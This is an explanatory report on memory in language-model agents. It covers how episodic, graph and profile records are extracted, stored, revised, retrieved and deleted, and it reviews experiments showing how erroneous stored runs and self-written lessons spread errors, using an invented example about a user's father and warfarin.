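# Memory in language-model agents: how stored episodes, knowledge graphs and personal profiles affect reliability, personalisation and the spread of errors

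## What an agent remembers and how a memory reaches its answer

A large language model is a program that continues a text. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and on its prompt, the text it receives. An agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, using tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter. The result of each step enters the prompt for the next. Researchers call the model inside an agent its backbone model.

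An agent's memory is text stored outside the language model, in a file or a database. The agent writes records there and copies some of them back into the prompt when a new task arrives. This lets an assistant take account of an allergy months after the user mentioned it, or a coding agent avoid a repair that failed last week. But a record that was wrong when the agent wrote it, or has become wrong since, looks the same in the prompt as a correct one.

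### Why the model needs an outside store

On its own, an agent's language model keeps nothing between calls. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023), a framework for describing agents, calls language models "stateless" for this reason. If a user mentions on Monday that she has moved to Lyon, the model's weights are unchanged on Tuesday, and the assistant can use the fact only if Tuesday's prompt contains it.

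The prompt has a maximum length, the context window, which developers count in tokens (words or pieces of words). *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) listed windows from 2,000 to 200,000 tokens, or roughly 20 to 4,000 chat messages, in figures from January 2024. Windows have grown since, yet the survey *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (Nguyen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) still judges it impractical to put a user's whole history into every prompt. One reason is that the computation in a standard model grows with the square of the text's length. Another is that irrelevant text can lower the quality of answers. *Generative Agents* (2023), which simulated a small town of language-model agents, warned that an agent's full record can distract the model. When the history is short, pasting all of it into the prompt is simple and discards nothing. Researchers use this full-context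 approach as a baseline to check whether a memory system is worth using.

Agent memory uses many of the same techniques as searching a fixed collection of documents, such as a company's manuals. According to the survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), the two traditionally differ in where the text comes from. Other people write the manuals, whereas the agent's own interactions keep adding to its memory. This distinction has blurred, according to the survey, but it matters for errors because an agent can write its own records badly.

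### Kinds of memory

Most of the names for types of memory come from psychology. In 1972 Endel Tulving distinguished episodic memory, of events at a particular time and place, from semantic memory, of general facts. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey that coded 435 works, counts this distinction among the field's foundations. *A Review of 40 Years of Cognitive Architecture Research* (2016) shows that designers of AI systems had adopted it, along with procedural memory for skills, well before language models became common.

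A language-model agent's working memory is, in practice, what its prompt contains during the current task. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* defines it slightly more broadly, as the data from which the agent's program assembles each prompt. Episodic memory stores records of particular events or past runs with their time and context, such as a user's message or the log of a failed purchase on a website.

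Semantic memory holds facts separately from the occasion on which the agent learned them. Many systems keep these facts in a graph memory, where nodes represent people, things and events, and labelled links connect them. For example, "Nadia lives in Lyon" becomes a link from Nadia to Lyon labelled "lives in". A graph can also store other data, and some of the graphs that Nguyen and colleagues describe keep the original messages as nodes, next to the facts that a model drew from them.

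Procedural memory is knowledge of how to do things. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* places it in both the model's weights and the agent's program code. Lessons, which are rules or skills that a model infers from past runs and stores, often serve a similar purpose. In practice, many systems also include a profile in every prompt, which is a compact record of lasting facts about one person, including their preferences and constraints.

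An agent's memory resembles human memory only loosely, so labels such as "semantic" and "episodic" indicate roughly what a store contains but don't reliably indicate how it behaves. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) argues that the 2023 framework separates semantic from episodic memory but doesn't give them different rules for updating or fading. A fact should stand until newer evidence replaces it, while a record of yesterday's conversation might reasonably fade. *Procedural Memory for Language Agents* (2026) notes that human memory systems also interact and gradually change into one another. An agent's stores do so only if a developer programs a step for it.

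### From a sentence to a record

Surveys divide the life of a memory in different ways. *Graph-based Agent Memory* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses four stages: extraction, storage, retrieval and evolution. This report uses five steps: extract, store, revise or delete, retrieve, and apply. It replaces "evolution" with revision and deletion, and adds a final step in which the model uses the memory.

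The following invented example goes through all five. On 3 March, in the middle of a conversation about train tickets, a user named Nadia writes to her assistant, "my father has stopped taking warfarin". Warfarin slows blood clotting, and people who take it have a higher risk of bleeding if they also take common painkillers such as ibuprofen. A later answer can therefore depend on who takes the drug and whether he still does.

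Extraction turns the conversation into candidate records. Some systems copy every message whole, and others have a language model pick out what seems worth keeping. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a system that admits too much turns a passing remark into a lasting fact about the user, while one that admits too little lacks the evidence when a later question needs it. An extractor looking for travel plans could easily drop Nadia's sentence. It could also credit the sentence to her, which is misattribution. If the sentence is shortened to "stopped taking warfarin", it loses the only words that point to her father and reads like a statement about Nadia, since most of what users write about themselves has no name in it.

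The memory that Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) built in *CAST* could help here. It labels the people who speak in a scene as main characters and the people they only mention as supporting characters, and files the scene under both. But it finds the mentioned people by searching for personal names, so it may miss "my father". An agent could also get the date wrong, because Nadia mentioned the change on 3 March but her father may have taken his last tablet in January.

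The next step is to store the result. The three stores would hold something like this:

| Store | Faithful record | Record that credits the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Episodic | 3 March: Nadia wrote, "my father has stopped taking warfarin" | 3 March: Nadia reported that she had stopped taking warfarin |
| Graph | Nadia's father → took → warfarin; ended by 3 March | Nadia → took → warfarin; ended by 3 March |
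| Profile | Father no longer takes warfarin | No longer takes warfarin |

The episodic record is the longest and the safest, because it keeps her wording. The graph makes it easy to connect the drug with other facts about the father if the program recognises "my father", "Dad" and his first name as the same person. If it creates three separate nodes, the drug is linked to only one of them, and a search that starts from another may miss it. In the profile, omitting a single word can make the record wrong.

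If the graph already held a link from the autumn saying that the father takes warfarin, revision should now mark that link as ended. Nguyen and colleagues warn against always preferring the newest record, because conflicts differ. Nadia's father stopping the drug is a change of state. If Nadia writes the next day that she meant a different drug, she is correcting an error, and the warfarin record was never true. If he pauses the drug before dental work and takes it otherwise, both records are true in their own circumstances. Some systems keep the old link and add an end date, including Zep, a graph memory that records when facts were true. If a system updates the graph but not the profile, the profile is left with a stale memory, which is a record that was once true and no longer is. If a doctor puts the father back on warfarin in June and Nadia never mentions it, nothing prompts the system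 to revise any of its memories.

Many systems also consolidate their records, which means rewriting them into shorter or more general ones. In *Generative Agents*, the program did this whenever the importance ratings of recent events added up to more than 150. It gave the model the 100 latest records, had it propose three questions, retrieved records for each question, and asked for general insights with the numbers of the records that supported them. It stored these insights, called reflections, beside the raw observations, with pointers to the evidence, and later reflections could build on earlier ones. In Nadia's case, a summary might shrink the day to "discussed trains and family" and omit the drug. A record that wrongly listed the treatment as hers could do more damage, by leading to a reflection that she is managing a clotting problem. Researchers use the term error propagation for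 cases where a wrong record shapes new work and the agent stores the result.

### Finding the record again

In May, Nadia asks, "Can Dad have ibuprofen for his knee?" By then the store may hold thousands of records, and retrieval has to select a few of them.

One common method compares embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, in such a way that texts with related meanings get lists pointing in similar directions. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two lists, which Hatalis, Christou and Kondapalli (2025), in *Review of Case-Based Reasoning for LLM Agents*, write as

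similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖).

The program multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of both lists. A value of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and a value near 0 means they have little relation. Nadia's question and the March record share hardly any words, but both concern a parent and a medicine, so their embeddings may well be close together. "My father takes warfarin" is also close, though, as is a record about Nadia's own tablets. Ma and colleagues describe this as a general problem in which vector search often treats similar items as equal.

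BM25, a standard keyword formula, scores each record by the query words it contains. Words that are rare across the store count for more than common ones, each repetition of a word adds less than the last, and the formula reduces the advantage that long records get from containing more words. If Nadia asks about "warfarin", BM25 should find the March message. But the message would score nothing on her actual question, because it contains "father" where she wrote "Dad" and doesn't mention ibuprofen. Some systems combine the two methods.

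Relevance need not be the only criterion. *Generative Agents* popularised a score with three parts:

score = α₁ × recency + α₂ × importance + α₃ × relevance.

Recency starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.995 for every hour of game time since the agent last retrieved the record, so it is about 0.89 after a day and 0.43 after a week. The language model rates importance from 1 (mundane) to 10 (extremely poignant) when the record is made. Relevance is the cosine similarity between the record and the current situation. The program rescales each part to between 0 and 1 and, in the original version, sets all three weights to 1. The top-ranked records that fit in the context window then enter the prompt.

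The score can rank an outdated record about Nadia's father above the March message. If the model first rated the March message as mundane, the message keeps that low rating. The score also measures recency from the last retrieval rather than from the event. Suppose the agent retrieved the old record, "father takes warfarin", yesterday when asked about his diet, but has not retrieved the March message for two weeks. Their recency values are then about 0.89 and 0.19, so the outdated record ranks higher if importance and relevance are equal.

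These settings date from 2023, but *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) reports that most retrieval-based memories still use the scheme. Its influence is easiest to see in simulations. *GATSim* (2025), a model of city traffic, keeps recency and importance and adds keyword, place and time matching. *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (2026) still has a language model estimate each record's importance.

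### What is always in the prompt

Search fails if nothing triggers it. MemGPT, which Packer and colleagues introduced in 2023, dealt with this by dividing memory as an operating system does, between fast main memory and a disk. The prompt always contained fixed instructions, a small block of key facts about the user and the agent's persona, and a queue of recent messages. Everything else was stored outside the prompt, in a database of all past messages ("recall storage") and a general text store ("archival storage"), and the model retrieved it with search commands. When the prompt was, for example, 70% full, the program warned the model to save anything important. When it was full, the program removed a batch of messages, such as half of them, and left a summary in their place.

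GPT-4 correctly answered 32.1% of questions about earlier chat sessions without MemGPT and 92.5% with it. However, the model without MemGPT received only a lossy summary of five sessions of about a dozen messages each. Assuming 50 tokens per message, as Packer and colleagues do elsewhere, the full text would have been about 3,000 tokens and would have fit easily in GPT-4's context window of about 8,000. The result is good evidence of how much a summary can lose, but it does little to show that the history had to be stored outside the context window.

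*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) recounts that MemGPT later became the platform Letta. Letta's *Agent memory & architecture* documentation still had always-visible "memory blocks" alongside searchable recall and archival memory. Letta's *MemFS* describes the current design, which uses ordinary text files. Top-level files load into the prompt on every turn, and the agent opens indexed folders only when it needs them. Embedding search is now optional. Coding agents follow the same division, with instruction files such as CLAUDE.md that load every session. Course slides from UT Austin note that text that always loads uses tokens in every session, while text loaded on demand uses them only on turns when the agent requests it.

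A line about the father in Nadia's profile would be in the prompt in May without any search. It would also be there, right or wrong, when she asks about a recipe. If the line exists only in the archive, the agent may have no sign that the fact exists and never search for it, which *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) calls "memory blindness".

The last step is to apply the record, and even a correct record can lead to a wrong answer. Given the March message, the model should not treat warfarin as a drug Nadia's father currently takes, though it might sensibly ask whether he takes something else instead. If he has restarted warfarin since then, the same message could lead the model to leave out a warning he needs. If Nadia asks about a painkiller for herself, the model may mistake her father's history for hers.

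### Changing a record and changing the weights

A parameter update changes the weights of the backbone model. Developers train the model further, for instance on examples of the answers they want (fine-tuning) or by rewarding successful attempts (reinforcement learning). *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* describes this as another form of learning, slower and more expensive than storing text.

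When an agent's memory changes, the new information is stored where a person can inspect it, in a database row, a link in a graph or a line in a file. Letta commits every edit to git, a version-control system, so a developer can see what a line used to contain and when it changed. The git history also keeps text that a user may want deleted.

Deleting a memory is harder than inspecting it, because agents write records from other records. If Nadia deletes her message, the link in the graph and the line in the profile remain. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) finds that current services let users delete prompts, sessions or single facts, but not everything derived from them. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, measured this problem on ten long conversations in which they had planted secrets. After ordinary deletion, an attacker with every file and the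 current keys could recover 70 of 71 deleted secrets. Encrypting each record under its own key and destroying the deleted record's key still left 67 recoverable, so nearly all of the leaked secrets could be recovered from text that the model had derived from the original.

Their remedy makes each record's key depend on the keys of everything the model saw when it wrote that record. Destroying the key to one item then makes every record derived from it unreadable, and the attacker recovered nothing. The method can also erase far more than the messages being forgotten. Forgetting 1% of the messages erased 73.0% of the derived records when the model had summarised whole sessions, but 3.8% when it had worked from four messages at a time. *Always-On Agents* found a mechanism for rolling back bad records in only 27 of its 435 works.

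According to *Learning to Remember* (2026), information stored in a model's weights is compact and immediately available but difficult to audit and delete, and an update can spread to unrelated contexts. The paper recommends keeping records outside the model of where each change came from, and testing whether the update altered only what the developers intended. If developers had fine-tuned an assistant on Nadia's conversations, they would have no line about warfarin to delete. They could restore an earlier copy of the weights and lose whatever else the model had learned since, or train it again and question it about her father to see what remained.

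## Past runs reused as examples: an experiment with three agents

An agent's episodic memory can consist of its own past runs, each stored as a task paired with the agent's output. The program then uses a few of these pairs as worked examples for similar tasks, and these examples can include failed runs.

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested the reuse of past runs as examples with three agents on sequences of 1,200 to 2,392 tasks. When the program stored every run, two of the agents did clearly worse than with a small, fixed memory. When it stored only runs that matched the correct answer, all three did better.

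### Three agents and four rules for storing a run

EHRAgent answers clinicians' questions about electronic health records by writing code that looks up the answer. It worked through 2,392 questions about MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. Its memory started with 100 entries. For each new question, it retrieved the four entries whose questions had embeddings closest to the new question's.

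AgentDriver plans a car's path for the next three seconds from the car's state, its goal and its recent movement. It drove through 2,000 scenes from the nuScenes dataset, starting with 180 records from the training data. A run counted as a success if the planned path was on average less than 2.5 metres from the correct one. The original AgentDriver retrieves three candidate records and has a language model choose the most relevant. Xiong and colleagues retrieved only the nearest record, which removed a step that might have caught a poor match.

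The third agent, CIC-IoT Agent, reads measurements of network traffic from internet-connected devices and picks one of 34 labels, most of them types of attack. It started with 100 records that GPT-4o had written from separate training data. It then classified 1,200 cases, retrieving three records for each. In most of the experiments, all three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

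Each agent began with the same starting memory under four different rules:

- Fixed memory: the program adds nothing.
- Add all: the program stores every run.
- Coarse filter: a language model decides whether to store the run. For EHRAgent this was only the agent's own signal that it had finished the task. For the other two, a separate prompt asked a model to judge the output.
- Strict filter: the program stores a run only if it agrees with the correct answer, or, for AgentDriver, if the path is within the 2.5-metre limit.

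The strict rule, which Xiong and colleagues call "human evaluation", simulates a human judge by comparing each output with the dataset's answer.

| Rule | EHRAgent: accuracy (records at end) | AgentDriver: success rate (records at end) | CIC-IoT Agent: accuracy (records at end) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed memory | 16.89% (100) | 40.53% (180) | 60.25% (100) |
| Add all | 13.04% (2,411) | 32.48% (2,125) | 60.00% (1,300) |
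| Coarse filter | 31.35% (1,881) | 37.03% (1,161) | 60.67% (1,083) |
| Strict filter | 38.86% (1,012) | 50.94% (1,178) | 63.33% (860) |

EHRAgent was three times as accurate with the strict filter as with the add-all rule, using less than half as many records. The strict filter's advantage over the fixed memory may come from the number of new examples, about 900, or from their quality, since all of them had passed the check. The comparison with add-all isolates the effect of the check better, because both memories grew and the one that grew more did worse. Over the sequence of tasks, accuracy kept rising under the strict filter but stayed flat or declined under the add-all rule.

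On EHRAgent, the coarse filter stored about 1,780 new runs, although the agent answered only about 750 questions correctly. At least 1,000 of the stored runs must therefore have been wrong, yet accuracy was still more than double that of the add-all rule. Perhaps runs that the agent never finished make especially bad examples, but the experiment did not test this.

On AgentDriver, the coarse filter did worse than adding nothing. The judge had instructions to check whether the path generally headed towards the goal, stayed in the drivable area and avoided collisions, and to accept small sideways movements. A path could meet these conditions and still be several metres from the correct one.

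The network results are much weaker evidence. Fixed memory, add-all and the coarse filter gave 723, 720 and 728 correct answers out of 1,200, differences small enough to be chance. The strict filter gave 760, but the tables show only one figure for each condition and no error ranges, so it's hard to tell how reliable even that gain is.

### Similar inputs bring similar outputs

To explain these results, Xiong and colleagues measured how similar each new task was to the tasks in the records the agent had retrieved for it, and how similar the outputs were. For EHRAgent, they compared questions by cosine similarity and outputs by a score from a program that detects plagiarised code. As the memory grew, the agent retrieved closer matches for each task and its outputs came to resemble the stored ones more closely, a pattern the researchers call experience-following.

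Following a retrieved example helps if its stored output is right. When AgentDriver's retrieved examples were close matches, its success rate was high with the strict filter and much lower with the add-all rule and the coarse filter.

The correlation alone does not prove that the agents copied anything. Similar tasks often have similar correct answers, so even an agent that ignored its memory could produce similar outputs. Xiong and colleagues also plotted running averages over the whole sequence, and two averages that both rise as the memory grows will correlate even if the measures are only weakly related on individual tasks. The definition of output similarity for AgentDriver is also unclear. In the main text, it compares the output with the retrieved record, but in the appendix it compares the predicted path with the correct path, which, taken literally, would measure accuracy.

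### Swapping stored outputs for correct ones

A second experiment gives better evidence that the stored outputs matter. For each storage rule on AgentDriver, Xiong and colleagues ran a variant that retrieved the same records for each task but replaced the agent's stored paths with the correct ones. Only the paths changed, so any difference in performance had to come from them.

The variants with correct paths did better almost at once. Under the add-all rule and the coarse filter, the gap then widened over more tasks, as expected if errors propagate. Under the strict filter, the gap narrowed, and after roughly 2,000 tasks the agent with its own stored paths slightly outperformed the variant with correct ones. This surprised Xiong and colleagues. It suggests that a path the model produced itself can be an easier example to follow than the dataset's path, provided it is accurate enough.

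They also added random errors, with a variance of 5, to the starting paths and kept the memory fixed. AgentDriver's performance dropped quickly within 500 tasks. Because the memory was fixed, new results could not affect later tasks, so the drop shows the direct effect of bad examples.

### How far the errors can spread: an invented example

Suppose an agent retrieves one stored run at random for each task. After retrieving a wrong run it errs 90% of the time, and after a right one it errs 10% of the time. These numbers are invented. If w is the share of stored runs that are wrong, the agent's error rate e is

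e = 0.9w + 0.1(1 − w) = 0.1 + 0.8w.

If the program stores everything, the share of wrong runs in the memory moves towards the agent's error rate. It stops moving when the two are equal, so w = e:

e = 0.1 + 0.8e

0.2e = 0.1

e = 0.5.

The agent ends up getting half its tasks wrong, but would get only 10% wrong if every run in its memory were correct.

Now add a filter that rejects 80% of wrong runs and keeps all right ones. Out of all new runs, a share of 0.2e is wrong and gets through, and a share of 1 − e is right and gets through. The share of wrong runs in the memory therefore settles at

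w = 0.2e / (0.2e + 1 − e) = 0.2e / (1 − 0.8e).

Putting this into the first equation gives

e = 0.1 + 0.16e / (1 − 0.8e).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − 0.8e and collecting terms gives

0.8e² − 0.92e + 0.1 = 0.

The solutions are about 0.12 and 1.03. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the agent's error rate settles at about 12%, with fewer than 3% of its stored runs wrong. A filter that caught only half of the wrong runs would lower the error rate to about 18%, so even a mediocre filter can prevent most of the damage if it keeps the good runs.

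But reaching 50% takes a long time. When the memory holds n runs, one more run changes the share of wrong ones by about (e − w) / n, or 0.2(0.5 − w) / n in this example. The distance from 50% therefore shrinks in proportion to n^−0.2, so it halves only when the memory grows 32-fold. An agent that starts with 100 correct runs would have an error rate of about 30% once it had stored 3,200. A test with a few hundred tasks could miss most of the eventual harm.

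In real use, an agent retrieves a wrong run mainly for tasks that resemble it, rather than at random, so the agent may repeatedly get one kind of question wrong while handling the others well. The average error rate would not show this.

### Correct runs that make poor examples

Some records closely matched the new task but were of little use. The agent retrieved them, but its output was quite different from the stored output. Xiong and colleagues call this misaligned experience replay. In their view, such a record gives the model little guidance, so the model relies on its own reasoning.

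In the conference version of the paper, published under the same title, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe the problem differently, as runs that seem correct but have limited or even misleading value as examples. In an invented example, EHRAgent has to count the patients who received a certain drug, and its code counts rows in the prescription table. Each patient has only one prescription for the drug, so the answer is right and the strict filter stores the run. If the agent then reuses the code for a drug that doctors prescribe repeatedly, it counts the same patients several times.

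A check made when the run is stored cannot detect this, because the answer was correct. The program can detect it later from how well the agent does on tasks where it uses the record as an example. The 2026 version describes these later results as free quality labels for the stored runs.

### Three rules for deleting records

Xiong and colleagues tested this idea in one of three deletion rules. The first rule, periodic deletion, ignores quality and removes records that the agent rarely uses. Let R(t) be the number of times the program has retrieved a record by time t, and let t′ be an earlier time. The program deletes the record if

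R(t) − R(t′) ≤ α.

For EHRAgent, the period was 200 tasks and α was 0, so a record was deleted if the agent had not retrieved it in that time. For the other two agents, the period was 300 tasks and α was 1.

The second rule, history-based deletion, uses the later results. Each time the agent retrieves a record, an evaluator scores the new run, which gives the scores u₁, u₂ and so on. The program deletes the record if

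R(t) > n and (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_R) / R(t) ≤ β.

The first condition prevents the program from dropping a record after one or two unlucky tasks. For all three agents, n was about 5. With the strict evaluator, β was 0.7 for EHRAgent, so the program removed a record if no more than 70% of the runs that used it were correct. AgentDriver's score was a distance, which reverses the inequality, so the program removed records whose later runs were off by more than 5 metres on average.

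The third rule combines the other two. The paper gives it as the product of the two conditions, which means a record would have to fail both tests to be deleted. That would delete fewer records than either test alone, but the combined rule left the smallest memory in every experiment. The program therefore evidently deleted records that failed either test.

The table shows accuracy, or success rate for AgentDriver, with the final number of records in parentheses. Within each row, the same evaluator selected which runs to store and, where the deletion rule used scores, which to delete.

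| Evaluator and deletion rule | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse, no deletion | 31.4% (1,881) | 37.0% (1,161) | 60.7% (1,083) |
| Coarse, periodic | 30.3% (379) | 36.4% (426) | 59.6% (163) |
| Coarse, history-based | 32.0% (1,818) | 34.0% (1,019) | 53.1% (1,115) |
| Coarse, combined | 29.5% (377) | 35.6% (372) | 53.8% (160) |
| Strict, no deletion | 38.9% (1,012) | 50.9% (1,178) | 63.3% (860) |
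| Strict, periodic | 39.0% (302) | 50.9% (467) | 61.8% (148) |
| Strict, history-based | 42.7% (784) | 51.8% (846) | 67.7% (755) |
| Strict, combined | 42.9% (248) | 49.8% (323) | 63.5% (82) |

Periodic deletion removed between 60% and 85% of the records and never lowered performance by more than two points, so most of what the agents had stored was redundant. History-based deletion with the strict evaluator improved all three agents. The records it removed from EHRAgent's memory mostly had similar questions but dissimilar code, which fits the explanation that it was removing misaligned examples.

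With the coarse evaluator, the same rule lowered the network classifier's accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%, or about 90 more wrong answers. The language model judging the runs had little knowledge of network attacks, and Xiong and colleagues explain that such a judge can remove useful records. They suggest fine-tuning it for the task. Until a developer has a judge that works, deleting by frequency of use seems safer.

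Xiong and colleagues also ran two tests under harder conditions. In the first, they sorted the tasks for EHRAgent and AgentDriver into three clusters and presented the clusters one after another, so that the kind of task changed abruptly. With filtering and deletion, the agents performed about as well as they did without the change, although on EHRAgent history-based deletion alone did worse than the combined rule. In the second, they capped EHRAgent's memory at its original 100 records. The agent still did better than with a fixed memory of the same size, because the program could replace weak records with better ones. Other systems, such as Memento, leave the store alone and train the selection of cases instead.

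### What newer models change

The strict filter is an oracle with access to the correct answer to every task. Deployed agents seldom have one. A coding agent can run tests, and a user may correct a wrong answer, but a clinician usually asks EHRAgent a question because she doesn't know the answer. The strict results show how much an agent could gain from good selection, but an ordinary filter may fall well short of that, as the coarse one did on AgentDriver.

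Xiong and colleagues repeated some of the AgentDriver runs with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 and saw the same trends. The repeats tested the fixed memory and the strict filter with and without deletion, but not the add-all rule, so the evidence that storing everything does harm comes only from GPT-4o-mini.

The closest tests with newer models use other agents, and in them storing every run looks much less harmful. In *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Reddy (2026) gave GPT-5-mini household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. It solved 86 out of 100 tasks on average without a memory and 97.5 with a memory of every run. Reddy then added three planted failures on the same task after each stored run, so that they made up 75% of the records. The share of retrieved records that met his test of relevance fell from 20.2% to 12.4%, because the failures closely resembled the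 new tasks. The agent still solved 95 out of 100 tasks, compared with 88 without a memory.

In the invented example, going from a clean memory to one that is 75% wrong would raise the error rate by 60 points. In this test it rose by two or three. One likely reason is that Reddy stored the outcome with each run, so the model had a record of which examples had failed, while the records in the 2025 experiment contained only a task and an output. The model is also stronger and rarely failed at these tasks in the first place. The test can't show which explanation is right. It used one benchmark, a single run of the planted-failure condition and only 100 tasks, which may be too few for errors to build up.

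Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) found similar results in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, which tested three open models (Llama-4-Scout, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma-4-31B) on household tasks, online shopping and simulated science experiments. Agents with the simplest memory, which kept every run and its outcome, outperformed agents without memory in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, by 4.7 to 23.3 percentage points. The study did not test a memory that stored only successful runs, which might have done better still. The paper's title refers mainly to a different danger, errors that return in the lessons an agent rewrites from its runs.

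Bad records still cause failures in other settings. *EchoTrail-GUI* uses a model to score practice runs for an agent that operates graphical interfaces, and stores only runs that score at least 4 out of 5.

*EchoTrail-GUI* (2025) reports that agents performed worse with low-quality runs in the prompt than with no memory at all. *REM* (Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that fix software bugs and found that putting even the right past run into the prompt, whole or as a summary, did not bring the benefits of the paper's own system. Accurate records may not be enough if the agent gets them at the wrong moment or in an unhelpful form.

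Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, collected 355 cases in which an agent using a 2026 model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, failed with a memory at a task it had solved three times out of three without one. A language model acting as judge traced 52% of these failures to a stored item that the agent had followed. In 70 cases the item was wrong, and in 41 it was valid but did not apply to the task, which resembles misaligned replay. The memories held mostly lessons and workflows drawn from past runs, so the figures don't carry over directly to memories that store raw runs. Some of the other failures were probably ordinary variation, since the agent also failed 9.7% of the tasks it usually solved when Lee and colleagues reran it without a memory.

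## Lessons an agent writes for itself: keeping them or discarding them

An agent can store a lesson from a run, such as "pick up an object before trying to heat it", instead of the whole run. A lesson takes one line where the run may take several pages, and it may help with tasks that look quite different from the original. But the model can misjudge which part of the run mattered or when the lesson applies. Two studies from 2026 suggest that agents should keep their raw runs and be far more selective about the lessons they keep.

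### Reflexion and ExpeL

Two systems from 2023 set the pattern for stored lessons. One of them, *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), had an agent write a short note after each failed attempt about what went wrong and what to try instead. The program added the note to the prompt for the next attempt at the same task and kept only the latest one to three notes. On the household tasks of ALFWorld, the agent solved 130 of 134 over 12 successive attempts, about 22 percentage points more than an agent that retried without notes.

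Shinn and colleagues also tested written reflections against raw records on 100 HotPotQA questions, which require facts from several Wikipedia articles. Adding a reflection raised accuracy by 8 points more than adding the latest failed attempt alone. This is good evidence that a reflection can contain something the model doesn't extract from the raw record by itself. However, the agent used each reflection only on the task that had produced it, so the experiment didn't test whether reflections help with other tasks.

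*ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to new tasks. The agent first collected successes and failures on training tasks. GPT-4 then read either a failed and a successful run at the same task or a batch of successes at different tasks, and updated a shared list of lessons by adding, editing, upvoting or downvoting them. Each new lesson started with a count of two. An edit or upvote raised the count by one, a downvote lowered it by one, and the program deleted the lesson at zero. For a new task, the prompt contained the whole list and the most similar successful runs. On ALFWorld, this agent solved 59.0% of tasks, compared with 54.5% with the retrieved runs alone.

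The count measures how often the model agreed with a lesson, not how often the lesson worked. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a system that instead counts how often the model independently arrived at the same lesson, and keeps that count when it merges lessons.

### How an error can survive deletion

Deleting a wrong lesson may not remove the error, because the model can later write the same mistake into a new lesson drawn from a run that the old one influenced. Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction. Unlike error propagation, it doesn't depend on the agent reusing the original wrong record.

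Suppose an agent stores the lesson "wash food before heating it". On its next task, to heat a potato, it makes an unnecessary trip to the sink, then heats the potato and succeeds. A developer deletes the lesson, but the run stays in memory as a success. When the model next looks for patterns in successful runs, it writes "take the food, wash it, heat it, then put it down". This brings back the wasted steps, and on a longer task they could cause the agent to use up the steps it is allowed before it finishes.

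Wang and colleagues looked for this process in their logs. They flagged a lesson if the agent's success rate on test tasks was at least 5 points lower when it had retrieved the lesson than when it hadn't. For each new lesson, they then traced which older lessons had been in the prompt during the runs that produced it. In most of the six settings they examined, a new lesson was more likely to be flagged if one of those older lessons was flagged. The largest gap was 55 points, for Llama-4-Scout on ALFWorld.

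This evidence is only correlational, so although error reproduction is a plausible mechanism, the audit can't establish that it happened. If an agent retrieves both the old and the new lesson mainly on difficult tasks, both will look harmful even if neither is. Three retrievals were enough for a lesson to be judged, and the paper doesn't report how many lessons were in each group. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't check the totals against the underlying logs.

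A small experiment tested the direct effect of wrong lessons. GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of skills for AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, with a correct rule in one version and an incorrect rule in the other. Qwen3-Coder-Next solved 23% of 30 tasks without skills, 40% with the correct ones and 20% with the incorrect ones. Compared with having no skills, it therefore solved about five more tasks with the correct rules and about one fewer with the incorrect rules.

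### Guidance written for one task

The design that Wang and colleagues propose, Anti-Persistence, stores every run with its outcome but never stores a lesson. When a new task arrives, the program uses the stored runs in one of four modes:

- None: it puts up to five similar runs straight into the prompt.
- Imitation: a model extracts useful patterns of action from similar successful runs.
- Strategic: a model turns successful runs into a plan with a sequence of subgoals.
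- Corrective: a model reads similar failures, with one success for contrast, and writes rules about what to avoid.

To choose a mode, the program keeps a log of which mode it used on each training task and how the task turned out. This is a bandit problem, named after slot machines, in which a program repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. It has to use the option that has worked best while still trying the others often enough to judge them. The program finds up to ten similar tasks in the log and gives each mode m the score

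score(m) = r(m) + c × √(ln N / n(m)).

Here N is the number of log entries it found, n(m) is how many of them used mode m, and c is 0.5. The first term, r(m), is the weighted average reward for mode m. A success earns 1 and a failure earns 0, minus 0.05 if the mode needed an extra call to the model. Each entry's weight is its similarity to the new task, multiplied by 0.998 for every step back in the log from the newest entry found.

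The second term favours modes with few trials. With ten entries, a mode with seven trials and an average reward of 0.40 scores 0.40 + 0.29 = 0.69. A mode with a single failed trial scores at least 0.71, so the program tries it again. The program also cycles through the modes in the first three rounds and afterwards picks one at random 10% of the time. If the tasks it finds in the log aren't similar enough, it uses the mode that has done best overall.

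Wang and colleagues illustrate the process with a constructed example in which an agent must heat an egg and put it on the dining table. The memory contains three failures at similar tasks: the agent tried to heat a tomato it wasn't holding, put a potato on the table before heating it, and searched cupboards for the microwave until it ran out of steps. Corrective mode has the best record on similar tasks and scores 1.19, ahead of 0.84 for strategic mode. The model writes three rules: hold the food before heating it, heat it before putting it down, and go straight to the microwave. The agent finishes in six steps. The program then saves the run and the result for corrective mode, and discards the rules.

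Discarding the rules prevents the agent from retrieving them again. But if one of them was wrong, a model could still pick up the mistake from the agent's actions in the saved run, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

### What ten rounds of learning showed

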